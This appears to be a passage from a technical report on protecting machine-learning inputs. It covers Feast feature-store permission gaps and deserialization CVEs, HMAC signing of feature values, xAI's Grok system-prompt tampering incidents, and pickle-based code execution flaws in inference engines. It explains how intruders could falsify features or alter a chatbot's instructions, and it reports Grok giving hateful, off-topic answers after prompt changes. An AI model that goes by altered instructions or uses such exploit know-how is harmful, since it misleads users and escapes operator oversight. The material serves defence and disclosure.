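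The *FRAUD-RLA* and *FraudBench* results favour models that rely on values customers cannot easily set, such as long card histories and the institution's own records. A feature store holds many of these values, so the more a company relies on them to resist fraudsters, the more an intruder gains from write access to the store.

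## Access control in the Feast feature store

To feed a fraud model a false purchase count, an intruder needs write access to the online store or to something that controls it. Feast has a detailed permission system that can block such access, but it is off by default in a standalone installation, and researchers disclosed several ways to bypass it in 2026.

### Servers, permissions and tokens

Feast can run as a registry server, an online feature server or an offline feature server. According to Feast's *Permission*, all three check permissions when a request arrives. Feast does not check permissions when a data scientist runs it as a library on a laptop and connects straight to the databases, because the requests don't go through any of these servers.

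A Feast permission consists of resources, actions and a policy. The resource is often a feature view, Feast's term for a group of related features, such as all the payment counts for a card. There are separate actions for reading and writing in the online and offline stores, and for creating, changing and deleting definitions. The policy usually lists roles. A payment company could let the role "fraud-pipeline" write card counts to the online store and the role "fraud-model" read them.

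Many companies run Feast on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a cluster of machines. Feast's *Kubernetes auth setup* describes policies based on a user's group or on a namespace, a named partition of the cluster. One policy combines the two but admits anyone who matches either, so an administrator who expects it to require both will let in too many people.

Feast treats the permissions in the registry as resources too, so anyone who can change them can grant themselves access to everything else.

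The server uses a token attached to the request to determine the caller's roles. With OpenID Connect (OIDC), a common standard for company logins, the token is a signed document from an identity provider containing the user's name, roles and an expiry time. The server checks the signature against the provider's public key and reads the roles. With Kubernetes, the token belongs to a service account, an identity for a program. The server verifies the token with Kubernetes and looks up the account's roles.

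Feast's *Authorization Manager* explains that the server's OIDC check verifies only a token's signature and expiry by default, so it accepts tokens that the same provider issued for other applications. The role check is then the only control that can deny those tokens access to features. The server also caches the provider's public keys for five minutes, so it can keep accepting tokens signed with a revoked key for that long. Operators can require tokens issued specifically for Feast and shorten the caching period.

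### What the default leaves open

If the configuration file has no authorization section, Feast does not enforce permissions. *Feast Launches RBAC!*, Martinoli and Arceo's post announcing role-based access control, gives backward compatibility as the reason, and Feast's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* lists it as a design requirement. Programs written before permissions existed send no token, so a server that required one would reject their requests. A fraud model, for example, could not fetch the features it needs to score payments properly. The concern was reasonable. Feast has since changed the default in its Kubernetes installer, and its setup guide now lists rejected requests after an upgrade as a common problem.

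Red Hat, a software company that includes Feast in its OpenShift AI platform, treated the old no_auth default itself as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-18941. Red Hat's *Default authentication mode is no_auth* (2026) points out that the installer set up one Feast installation shared by several teams, with no login proxy in front of it. Without added network restrictions, any program in the cluster could reach the servers. *CVE-2026-18941*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists running code and gaining access to other teams' data among the consequences. An attacker could change a prediction without exploiting another flaw, because the online server would accept an ordinary write request from anyone.

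Red Hat proposed that the installer turn on Kubernetes authentication, and that the Feast library refuse to run without authentication unless someone explicitly accepts the risk. Feast has made the change to the installer. Its documentation still describes standalone installations as having no authorization by default.

The installer's new default authenticates callers, but until someone defines a permission, every authenticated caller has full access and the server logs a warning. Kubernetes normally gives every program it runs a service account token. An attacker who took over an unrelated web server in the same cluster could therefore probably still use its token to overwrite a purchase count.

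Defining only a few permissions can leave resources exposed, because Feast lets any user do anything to a resource that no permission matches. Permissions can select resources by tag, a label such as "risk level: high". If someone removes the tag from a feature view and no other permission covers it, the feature view becomes open to everyone. A Feast command lists the uncovered resources, but a catch-all permission that admits only administrators is a more durable remedy because it covers every resource.

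### Flaws that bypassed the checks

A feature definition can contain code, such as a short Python function that compares a payment with the customer's usual spending. Feast uses the dill library to convert the function into bytes, which it stores in the registry. Unpacking such bytes can run any code hidden in them.

In CVE-2026-56121, the registry server unpacked the function in a newly submitted definition before checking whether the sender had permission. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-56121* warns that turning on authorization therefore doesn't protect affected versions. NVD describes the flaw as allowing remote code execution under Feast's service account. Red Hat's testers could exploit Feast 0.62.0 only when someone had explicitly started a registry server, which a default OpenShift AI installation doesn't do. An attacker who controlled a registry server could redefine the hourly purchase count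 as zero for every card.

The weakness was not hard to find. On 19 March 2026, three people reported Feast's use of dill to huntr, a site that pays for bug reports, and the site marked all three reports as duplicates (*feast-dev / feast*). One reporter counted nine unsafe places in the code. Version 0.63.0, released on 4 May, fixed the weakness in the registry server (*github feast-dev/feast v0.63.0*, 2026).

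Red Hat's *Unsafe dill deserialization of registry-stored UDFs* (August 2026) describes a broader problem, CVE-2026-18948, and lists six files in which Feast unpacks stored functions without validating them. If one team stores a malicious function, the shared feature server later loads it from the registry and runs it with the server's privileges. The attacker doesn't need an account if authentication is off. The report also describes a registry server that unpacks definitions before checking permissions, much as in CVE-2026-56121. It concerns Red Hat's own copy of the code, which may have lacked the May fix.

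Of the four flaws, this one allows the most selective changes to predictions. Every stored value passes through the feature server on its way to the model. Code running there could report zero purchases for one stolen card and the correct number for all the others. The database would stay correct, so comparing it with the payment log would not reveal the change. Red Hat recommended documenting that permission to write to the registry amounts to permission to run code on the feature server. For the long term, it proposed dropping dill and either running functions from readable source text under restrictions or allowing only a limited data query language.

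Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-23537 without a feature definition or a login. Anyone who could reach the feature server's endpoint for saving documents could write JSON files to the server's disk. Feast tried to limit where the files could go, but attackers could bypass the limit and overwrite configuration files or startup scripts, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-23537*. A changed configuration could make the server fetch features from a database the attacker controls. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23537* rates the threat to integrity as high and the threat to confidentiality as none, and credits its employee Jitendra Yejare with the discovery. NVD lists versions before 0.59.0 as affected, but Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting feast package, versions [,0.60.0)* (2026) advises upgrading to 0.60.0, which is the safer choice.

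When one Feast server calls another, it sends an internal token, and the receiving server grants the request regardless of the configured permissions. In CVE-2026-92787, the OIDC code accepted a forged internal token without verifying its signature. vuln.today's *Feast*, a page of vulnerability records, describes the result as unchecked read and write access to features, data sources and permission policies. An attacker could write a false feature value, such as zero, directly to the online store, or first edit the permissions so that later writes from an ordinary account looked legitimate. The flaw affects only installations whose operators had turned on OIDC authentication.

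vuln.today lists no patch for this flaw. Feast's development documentation now says that a server trusts an internal token only when its signature matches a secret the servers share. That is probably the repair, but Feast doesn't give a release number there. The repair also depends on keeping the secret private. A huntr report from March, which its submitter later closed, alleged that one of Feast's installation packages contained a fixed secret that operators could not replace. If every installation used the same secret, anyone with a copy of the package could sign a token. Feast now tells operators to use a private random string of at least 32 bytes, or to leave the setting empty and turn off calls between servers.

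MITRE, which runs the CVE system, lists Red Hat's fixes for CVE-2026-18948 in its official record, *unsafe dill deserialization of registry-stored udfs* (2026). The version updated on 19 November shows repaired feature-server images for three OpenShift AI releases, but lists 14 other images, for notebooks and data pipelines, as still affected.

| Flaw | Affected | Fix as of 5 December 2026 | Exploitation |
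|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-56121 | Feast before 0.63.0, with a registry server running | 0.63.0 | Public exploit code, no recorded attacks |
| CVE-2026-18948 | Red Hat's Feast images; the record gives no range for Feast itself | Feature-server images for OpenShift AI 2.25, 3.3 and 3.4 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded none as of 11 August |
| CVE-2026-23537 | Feast before 0.59.0 or 0.60.0, depending on the source | 0.60.0 | No known public exploit code or recorded attacks |
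| CVE-2026-92787 | Feast up to and including 0.66.0, with OIDC | No patched release listed | No known public exploit code |

The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none happened, because companies usually keep feature stores on private networks and outsiders are unlikely to notice a false purchase count.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-18947, let callers overwrite live features without running any code. Red Hat reports that any authenticated user could send a single request that made the feature server reload every team's features from the offline store. An intruder who had already planted a false value in that store could use the reload to push it into live predictions without waiting for the scheduled job. Otherwise, the reload might only restore correct values.

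### A sounder design

The payment company's streaming job only needs to write purchase counts, and the service that runs the fraud model only needs to read them. If each has its own identity with only that permission, a thief who steals the model service's token can read the counts but cannot change them. A third identity should publish new feature definitions, with no access to the live values.

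Using one identity both to publish feature definitions and to serve features removes the separation between their permissions. Red Hat's *feast apply CronJob runs user Python with feature-server SA* (2026) describes a scheduled publishing job that ran each team's Python code under the feature server's service account, so a team's code could obtain that account's token.

Permissions need to be set separately for each feature group. The marketing team's pipeline may need to update a customer's favourite shop category, but it doesn't need to change hourly purchase counts. If it can write to the whole online store, an attacker could exploit a flaw in a marketing script to change those counts and get payments on stolen cards approved.

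These controls don't help if people can connect directly to the database behind Feast. Network rules should allow only the feature servers and approved pipeline jobs to connect, each with its own database account. The company can also run separate feature servers for reads and writes, and give the read server a read-only database account. A malicious function on the read server could still return false values, but it could not write them to the store.

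Amazon SageMaker Feature Store, a managed service, enforces more access control by default. Customers can reach the online database only through Amazon's interface, which checks every call against the account's access rules. Administrators can grant read and write permissions separately and limit either to a single feature group. A new identity has no access until someone grants it, whereas Feast leaves a resource open if no permission matches it. Amazon can also log individual reads and writes if customers turn this on. The offline store is the weak spot because it sits in the customer's own storage bucket, and anyone who can write to that bucket can alter the training data without calling the feature store.

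#### Reviewing and restoring definitions

Because a definition can run code, a second person should review every change, and only the publishing job should be able to write to the registry. Each approval has to apply only to the exact text the reviewer read. According to vuln.today's entry on CVE-2026-55563, Feast's own system for testing proposed changes kept a maintainer's approval in force after the contributor added new code. Someone could therefore get a harmless change approved, then add code that ran with access to the project's cloud credentials. Feast fixed this in version 0.65.0. A company can avoid the same mistake by tying each approval to a hash of the reviewed definition and having the publishing job reject anything else.

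Versioning helps people find and undo a bad change. Arceo's *Feast Introduces Experimental Feature View Versioning* describes a system that saves a snapshot whenever someone changes a feature view's fields, data source or code. To roll back, a developer names an earlier version and publishes again. Each version has its own table in the online store, so a faulty new version cannot overwrite the old one's values. A model can also read a particular version, but only if the online store is SQLite, a small embedded database that a large payment company would be unlikely to use as its online store.

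The snapshots leave out changes that matter for security. Feast updates tags in place without saving a new version, so the version history wouldn't show that someone had opened a feature view to every user by removing a tag. Changing the time limit after which a feature counts as too old doesn't save a new version either. Arceo promises a record of who changed what and when, but the sample version list in the post shows only times and identifiers, with no names.

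Companies need a separate audit log that records the caller, the action, the resource, and the old and new values. They should send it to a system that the Feast servers can add to but not edit. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the registry could also tamper with the record of changes. Feast also cannot delete old versions yet, so a malicious function may remain in the registry after a rollback, and someone could later restore it by mistake.

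Restoring an old definition doesn't repair the stored values. If an attacker redefined the hourly count as zero on Monday and staff restored the old definition on Tuesday, the old version's table might still hold Monday's numbers, because Feast doesn't update inactive versions. Staff have to recompute the counts from the payment log before the model uses them again. They also need to find the payments the model approved in the meantime, which they can do only if the company logged the feature values behind each decision.

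### Signing each feature value

Access control decides who may write to the store. If an intruder gets past it, for instance with a stolen database password, the model service can still detect many false values if the pipeline attaches a message authentication code to each one. The pipeline and the model service share a secret key k, and the pipeline computes

code = HMAC(k, entity ‖ feature ‖ value ‖ time ‖ version)

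The entity is the card, the version identifies the feature's definition, and ‖ means joining one piece of data to the next. HMAC is a standard construction that applies a hash function H, such as SHA-256, twice:

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here m is the message, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ipad and opad are fixed constants. Without the outer hash, someone who has the SHA-256 hash of the key and message could extend the message and compute a matching hash without knowing the key. The pipeline also has to mark where each field ends. Otherwise card 12 followed by 34 would produce the same string as card 123 followed by 4.

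When a payment arrives, the model service fetches the value, time, version and code. It recomputes the code using the card and feature it asked for, rather than any names stored in the record, and compares the two. Suppose a card has a true count of six at 14:05:

| What the intruder does | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the six to a zero and keeps the code | The code doesn't match |
| Copies a signed zero from another card | The code doesn't match, because the card differs |
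| Copies a signed zero from the same card's refund count | The code doesn't match, because the feature differs |
| Puts back the card's own signed zero from 13:05 | The code matches, but the time is an hour old |
| Deletes the record | There is no code to check |
| Takes over the pipeline and signs a new zero | The code matches and the time is current |

A deleted record is hard to distinguish from a new card, which has no record either. The service could check both cases against the payment log, which is slower but avoids automatically counting a missing record as zero purchases.

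#### Replayed values

Putting back an old signed value is called a replay. Because the code still matches, the service also has to check that the value is recent:

now − time ≤ A

where A is the maximum age the company accepts. In Rajula's pipeline, one feature could be 25 seconds old, before any reading delay, without anything being wrong. With A at 30 seconds, the service would reject the zero from 13:05. An intruder could still replay a value from 20 seconds ago, but that gains little, because honest values can lag by nearly as much. Since the code covers the time, the intruder cannot relabel an old value as new.

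An age limit of 30 seconds would reject correct records for idle cards, whose count of payments in the past hour can stay at zero for weeks. The pipeline could re-sign every record every 30 seconds, but with 100 million cards that means about 3.3 million writes a second.

A hash tree uses fewer resources. The pipeline hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until a single hash covers the whole store. Every few seconds it signs that top hash together with the current time. With 100 million cards, the model service can verify any record against the top hash using about 27 further hashes, because 2 to the power of 27 is roughly 134 million. An intruder who puts back an old record would also need an old top hash, which the service would reject as out of date. If the pipeline keeps the cards in sorted order, the service can also use the tree to confirm that a record is really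 absent, and so detect deletions.

Amazon's managed store has a simpler rule against old data. If a write has an earlier event time than the record already in the online store, Amazon adds it only to the offline store. This prevents a delayed job from accidentally replaying old values. But the caller supplies the event time, so an intruder with write permission can attach a new time to an old value.

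#### Costs and limits

An HMAC with SHA-256 adds 32 bytes. If a model reads 200 features, a separate code for each would add 6.4 kilobytes per card, or 640 gigabytes for 100 million cards. One code over a card's whole feature group would add only 3.2 gigabytes in total and would also stop an intruder from combining an old purchase count with a new spending average. But the pipeline would have to sign the whole group again whenever one feature changes, which is difficult when separate jobs update different features.

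With HMAC, every team whose models read the card counts holds the key and could forge values. Digital signatures avoid this but take longer to compute and verify.

The model service should check the codes. If the feature server checks them and passes on only the values, an attacker who exploits CVE-2026-18948 can change the values after the check. The pipeline can't sign a feature that the feature server computes later, during the request, such as the ratio of a payment to the customer's average. For such a feature, the pipeline can sign the average, but the model service would have to compute the ratio itself.

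Feast's permission documentation describes signed tokens but not signed feature values, and it is unclear whether any commercial feature store offers signed values. The AWS Database Encryption SDK, a client library, can sign items before storing them in DynamoDB, one of the databases Feast supports. A company would have to build the library into Feast's code for reading and writing data and add its own protection against replays.

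A signature cannot protect a feature value when an attacker controls the job that holds the signing key. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11157* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the Kubernetes job that loads features into Feast's online store. In version 0.53.0, someone able to edit the job's configuration files could run commands on the machine running the job. If that machine also held the signing key, the attacker could sign a false count of zero with the current time, the right card and the right version, and the model service would accept it. The attacker could instead corrupt the payment records the job reads, and the job would then compute the wrong count and sign it. To detect either attack, the company needs to compute the count separately from a payment log that the attacker cannot change.

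## The unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's system prompt is also a stored value, and anyone who can write to it can change the answers. In February and May 2025, the AI company xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without approval. xAI's accounts describe people who already had access to the system, and neither mentions a break-in.

### One edit reaches every request

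In the function y = S(W, c, r), the system prompt is part of the context c, like a stored purchase count. But a false purchase count affects only one card, and all the chatbot's users share the same system prompt, so editing the prompt is closer to redefining a feature in the registry. The weights still match their fingerprint and the users' messages are unaltered, so checking them would not reveal the edit.

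The inference engine processes the new instructions as it would any other text. The altered part matches no cached block, so the engine computes new keys and values for it, and does so correctly even though the change was unauthorised.

### February 2025: an instruction to ignore sources

A few days after Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 3 model, users of the social network X noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line was among the instructions for using search results, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), so it affected which sources the model used in its answers. Grok had been naming both men as leading sources of misinformation on X, and those answers quickly became milder.

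Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. xAI had reversed it by 23 February, but it is unclear when the employee added the line or how long it was in use.

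Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should" because xAI had left the prompt open for users to read. That openness did expose the line, but his account also means that one employee could add an instruction affecting every user without a second person approving it.

### May 2025: answers about South Africa

The second change was much more conspicuous. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone modified the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, according to an xAI statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. That day, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and the streaming service HBO Max with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of a campaign of killing. The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot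 after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) notes that South Africa's government says there is no evidence of persecution.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked Grok whether it was true. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok's reply began by discussing white genocide. When other users objected that an answer was off topic, Grok apologised and then brought up white genocide again, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

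Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these made nearly identical points. She suspected that whoever did it had meant the response to appear less often. If she was right, an edit that applied only to questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies continued for several hours on Wednesday and seemed to have stopped by Thursday. Late on Thursday, more than a day and a half after the edit, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and that someone had circumvented its code review process. News reports attributed the change to an employee. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* points out that xAI did not name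 the person responsible, publish the altered text or explain how the change got past review. Musk has promoted the same claim about South Africa, but Gizmodo found no proof that he was involved in the change.

Without those details, outsiders can't tell what xAI needed to fix. The employee may have had direct write access to the live prompt, a reviewer may have approved the change without reading it, or an emergency procedure may have skipped review.

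The cause of another answer is also disputed. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, refers to an xAI statement linking this answer to the unauthorised change, but The Decoder reported on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. Another possible cause is the official prompt that xAI published that week, which included the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". If that line produced the answer, Grok was following instructions xAI intended, and a safeguard against unauthorised edits would not have prevented it.

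### July 2025: old instructions return

In July, Grok posted antisemitic statements praising Hitler. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072*, which records the May event, lists this as a separate incident, and xAI attributed it to a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code elsewhere in the system unexpectedly added discarded instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. One instruction was to follow the tone and context of the user's post. xAI said this made Grok go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread instead of refusing, KEYT reports.

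The wrong instructions again caused the answers. By xAI's account, they came from a change to the serving code S that altered the context c it assembled, and nobody had edited the prompt without permission. A reviewer who checked only edits to the prompt file might have missed the change.

Grok's answers also went wrong that month without any change by xAI. According to the company, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet when users asked for one and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then adjusted the prompt and published the edits.

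### What xAI's remedies can do

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Only the extra review could stop a bad instruction before users see its effects. But xAI already had a review process in May, and someone got around it. Another rule for employees would add little unless the system also blocks unreviewed changes. Two months later, xAI was still being asked which checks it had introduced, in the letter on Senator Hickenlooper's site.

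A monitoring team cannot prevent a change, but it can shorten the time it stays live. The July incident is discouraging because it lasted 16 hours, longer than the one in May, and began late at night, when a round-the-clock team should be most useful. It is unclear whether the team was already working by then.

Publishing the prompt does not directly prevent unauthorised changes, but it may deter an employee who expects the public to notice them. It is also the only one of the three measures that gives users some protection from xAI itself, because an instruction ordered by management would pass internal review. Golbeck worried most that "the people who are in charge of these algorithms" could easily manipulate what users take to be true.

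By this measure xAI did better than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that xAI regularly released its full prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems. Anthropic published prompts for its models, but these did not apply to customers using the models through its API.

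### Whether the published prompt is the one in use

Outsiders can't confirm that the text on GitHub is the text Grok receives, and the July incident gave them a reason to doubt it. In its explanation, xAI quoted an instruction telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this line had never appeared in the published history. He noted that xAI updated the repository by hand and urged the company to publish each prompt automatically when it goes live. Automatic publication would prevent forgotten updates, but anyone who changed the live prompt by another route would bypass it.

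xAI lists the repository's main language as Jinja, which is used to write templates. A template can contain blanks and conditions that a program fills in for each request. Even an accurate copy may therefore not show the complete text the model reads.

Asking the chatbot for its prompt is unreliable too. In July, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, for its instructions and got a message that it could not show them. Willison first took this for deliberate concealment, then added that it might be a display fault. He also warned that a prompt Grok 4 Heavy produced for another user might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a search. The same caution applies to the claim in Grok's May replies that its makers had told it to treat white genocide as real.

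Even a correct published prompt would not show everything that controls Grok's answers. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted the probabilities of certain outputs. When someone asked for openness about such controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point". Repeated outside tests can show that answers have changed, and attestation could in principle link a published prompt to the software a server has loaded.

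### Change control for prompts and settings

An operator can prevent much of this by managing the prompt as carefully as the service's code. The same process should cover the chat template, search instructions, adapters, settings such as sampling temperature, and the code that combines them.

#### Approval and signing

One person proposes a change to the instructions and another approves the exact text. Only an automated release job can then write to the live system. If engineers keep their own write access, they can skip approval, as an employee did in February. Emergencies need a separate account that expires after a short time and alerts other staff whenever someone uses it.

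After approval, the release job signs a short record:

m = version ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(template) ‖ H(settings)

H is again a hash function. When a server loads the configuration, it verifies the signature, recomputes the three hashes from its own files and compares them with the record. It also rejects any version number lower than the last one it accepted, to prevent replays of old prompts.

These hashes would probably not have caught the July error, because the old instructions came in through code. The release job should also build the complete prompt for an imaginary user on a fixed date, show reviewers how it differs from the previous one, and add its hash to the signed record. Each server builds the same test prompt when it starts and compares its hash with the signed one. If a code update brought back discarded instructions, reviewers would see them as new text, provided the test used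 the same code as real requests.

#### Alerts

Someone who controls a server's code can falsify these checks, so a separate program should compare the prompts in use with the approved releases every minute or so and alert staff to any difference. In May, such an alert could have reached xAI's staff a few minutes after 3:15 a.m.

The operator can also send ordinary test questions to the live system and look for strange answers. If a change affects a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is

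1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If half of all answers were off topic, ten questions would reveal the problem 99.9% of the time. If an instruction affected one answer in a thousand, it would take about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Comparing hashes works equally well in both cases, because it doesn't depend on what the new instruction does.

Judging by xAI's accounts, the measures would have worked differently in each incident:

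| Incident | Only the release job can write | Hash of the prompt file | Hash of the complete prompt | Ten ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: employee adds a line without asking | Blocks it | Shows the change | Shows the change | Probably show nothing |
| May: someone gets around review | Blocks it, unless that person controls the job | Shows the change | Shows the change | Show the change |
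| July: code update restores old instructions | Doesn't block it | Shows no change | Shows the change | Probably show nothing |

Ordinary, polite test questions would probably not have revealed the July problem, because Grok was matching the tone of hateful threads.

Staff also need an alert when review itself stops. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) describe such a failure at Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, though it involved edits to articles rather than a chatbot's prompt. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reports another failure in 2026, a breach of confidentiality in which Grok Build, a coding agent from the company now called SpaceXSI, leaked data from thousands of users.

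#### Rollback

The operator should keep the last approved configuration ready so that one engineer can restore it with a single command. That engineer doesn't need a second approval, because two people have already agreed to the text. The release job has to give the restored prompt a new version number, or the servers will reject it as out of date.

Grok reads earlier posts in a thread, so a bad answer can still influence its later replies after the operator restores the prompt. The operator should record which prompt version produced each answer so that staff can find and hide the affected ones. X appears to have deleted many of Grok's replies in May. That kept them out of later conversations, but it also removed evidence that outsiders could have used to work out what the altered prompt contained.

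## How inference engines came to run attackers' code

xAI's accounts of the Grok incidents describe people who already had access to the system. A stranger without an account can gain even more control if the inference engine runs code that arrives inside a message, a model file or a request. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found such flaws in at least ten inference engines and supporting programs. Most of the flaws came from one way of passing Python objects between processes.

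### Why reading data can run code

The processes in an inference engine constantly send each other Python objects. For example, when a request ends, one process may send another an instruction to free the memory that held the request's cached keys and values. The sender converts the object to bytes (serialization), and the receiver converts the bytes back into an object (deserialization).

A data-only format such as JSON can represent only text, numbers, lists and similar values, and the receiving program's own code determines what happens to them. Pickle, a format built into Python, can handle many more kinds of object because it also stores instructions for rebuilding them. Python executes those instructions while it reads the data, according to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

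A pickle instruction can name a function and supply its arguments, and Python will call that function when it loads the message. A legitimate message names the function that builds a request to free memory, but an attacker's message can name one that runs a command on the server. The attacker doesn't need to corrupt memory or guess a password, because pickle is designed to make these calls.

Dill, the format behind Feast's deserialization flaws, extends pickle to objects that pickle can't serialize, such as functions a program creates while running. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026) points out that dill can do everything pickle can, so it gives an attacker more options than pickle does.

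Developers sometimes check a message's type only after unpickling it, when any code in the message has already run. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that LMDeploy, an open-source inference engine, unpickled requests to free cached data before checking that they were such requests. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports a similar flaw in LMCache, which stores cached keys and values for engines such as vLLM. Its server unpickled part of a message before checking the message's type.

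A check that happens after a file's code has run can still pass. CERT/CC built a test file for an SGLang script that replays crash records. The file ran its code and then produced a valid, empty record, so the script continued normally. Orca Security, whose researcher reported the related flaws, said the person running the script might have noticed nothing.

Python lets developers restrict which functions a pickle may call, but SecureLayer7 advises against relying on these restrictions because researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

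### How the flaw spread

In September 2024, the security company Oligo found that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models, unpickled any data sent to one of its network sockets, which did not require authentication. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* traces the flaw to a convenience function in pyzmq, the Python version of the messaging library ZeroMQ. The function's two lines receive the bytes and unpickle them, so a developer can call it without mentioning pickle in their own code.

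Meta replaced pickle with JSON 11 days after Oligo reported the flaw. The maintainer of pyzmq called Meta's use of the function on an open socket "an unsafe choice". The library's documentation now warns against this use and shows how to sign messages instead.

Lumelsky (2025) reported in *ShadowMQ* that Oligo had since found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied whole files from one project to another with few changes, a pattern he named ShadowMQ. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both.

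The copying that Lumelsky documents starts with vLLM, and he gives no example of a file that vLLM took from Meta. His examples therefore don't establish The Hacker News's claim that Meta's flaw was the root cause of the others. Oligo found Meta's flaw first, but some of the projects may have made the same mistake independently, since pyzmq made it easy.

The projects responded to the flaw in different ways. Modular switched to msgpack, a data-only format. NVIDIA kept pickle in TensorRT-LLM but added an HMAC check in version 0.18.2, so the engine accepts messages only from senders with the secret key. vLLM left the vulnerable code in its old engine, V0, and made a new engine the default. Lumelsky counts that as a fix, but The Hacker News lists the flaw as addressed rather than fixed, which is more accurate for anyone who still runs V0. Vulners' *GHSA-9PCC-GVX5-R5WM Remote Code Execution Vulnerability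 in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* adds that the flaw applied only when V0 split a model's arithmetic across several machines. When Lumelsky published in November 2025, Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. It identified them by the greeting ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens. The greeting doesn't show whether the program behind the socket uses pickle, so the count is a measure of careless exposure, not of how many servers an attacker could take over.

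vLLM's history shows how a repair in one place can leave the next one open. The project connects to Mooncake, a system for sharing cached keys and values between machines. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) describes a code-execution flaw in that connection, which vLLM fixed in version 0.8.0. About six weeks after that advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) recorded another flaw in the same connection, again with pickle and again on sockets open to every network the machine belonged to.

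### The same flaw in 2026

In February 2026, after ShadowMQ, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported two more sockets in SGLang that unpickled messages from anyone. The first, CVE-2026-3059, served image and video generation. The second, CVE-2026-3060, was part of a feature that runs the encoder separately from the rest of the model. The encoder turns inputs such as images into numbers for the language model. A server was at risk only if its operator had enabled one of these features, so ordinary text-only servers were safe from both flaws.

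The code for the first socket had a setting for the network address but ignored it and listened on every address, so an operator who had restricted the setting would still have had an open port. SGLang's maintainers didn't answer Orca or CERT/CC, and Orca published in March, warning that there was no patch. CERT/CC's note, updated on 7 April, lists version 0.5.10 as the fix.

Orca counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that unpickled data, so further discoveries were likely. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described another open socket in the image and video system, CVE-2026-7301. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described a fourth, CVE-2026-14890, in a backup system for very large models. By then, the maintainers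 had started replacing pickle with msgpack, but pickle remained the default.

Other projects made the same mistake. LightLLM can run prefill, which reads the prompt, and decode, which writes the answer, on separate machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) reports that the coordinating machine unpickled data received over WebSocket connections. Seven months later, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) reported that another LightLLM service unpickled the first message from any caller. Two reports also cover KTransformers. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes an open ZeroMQ socket in the scheduler of versions up to 0.5.3, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) lists the same kind of socket in versions up to 0.6.3.

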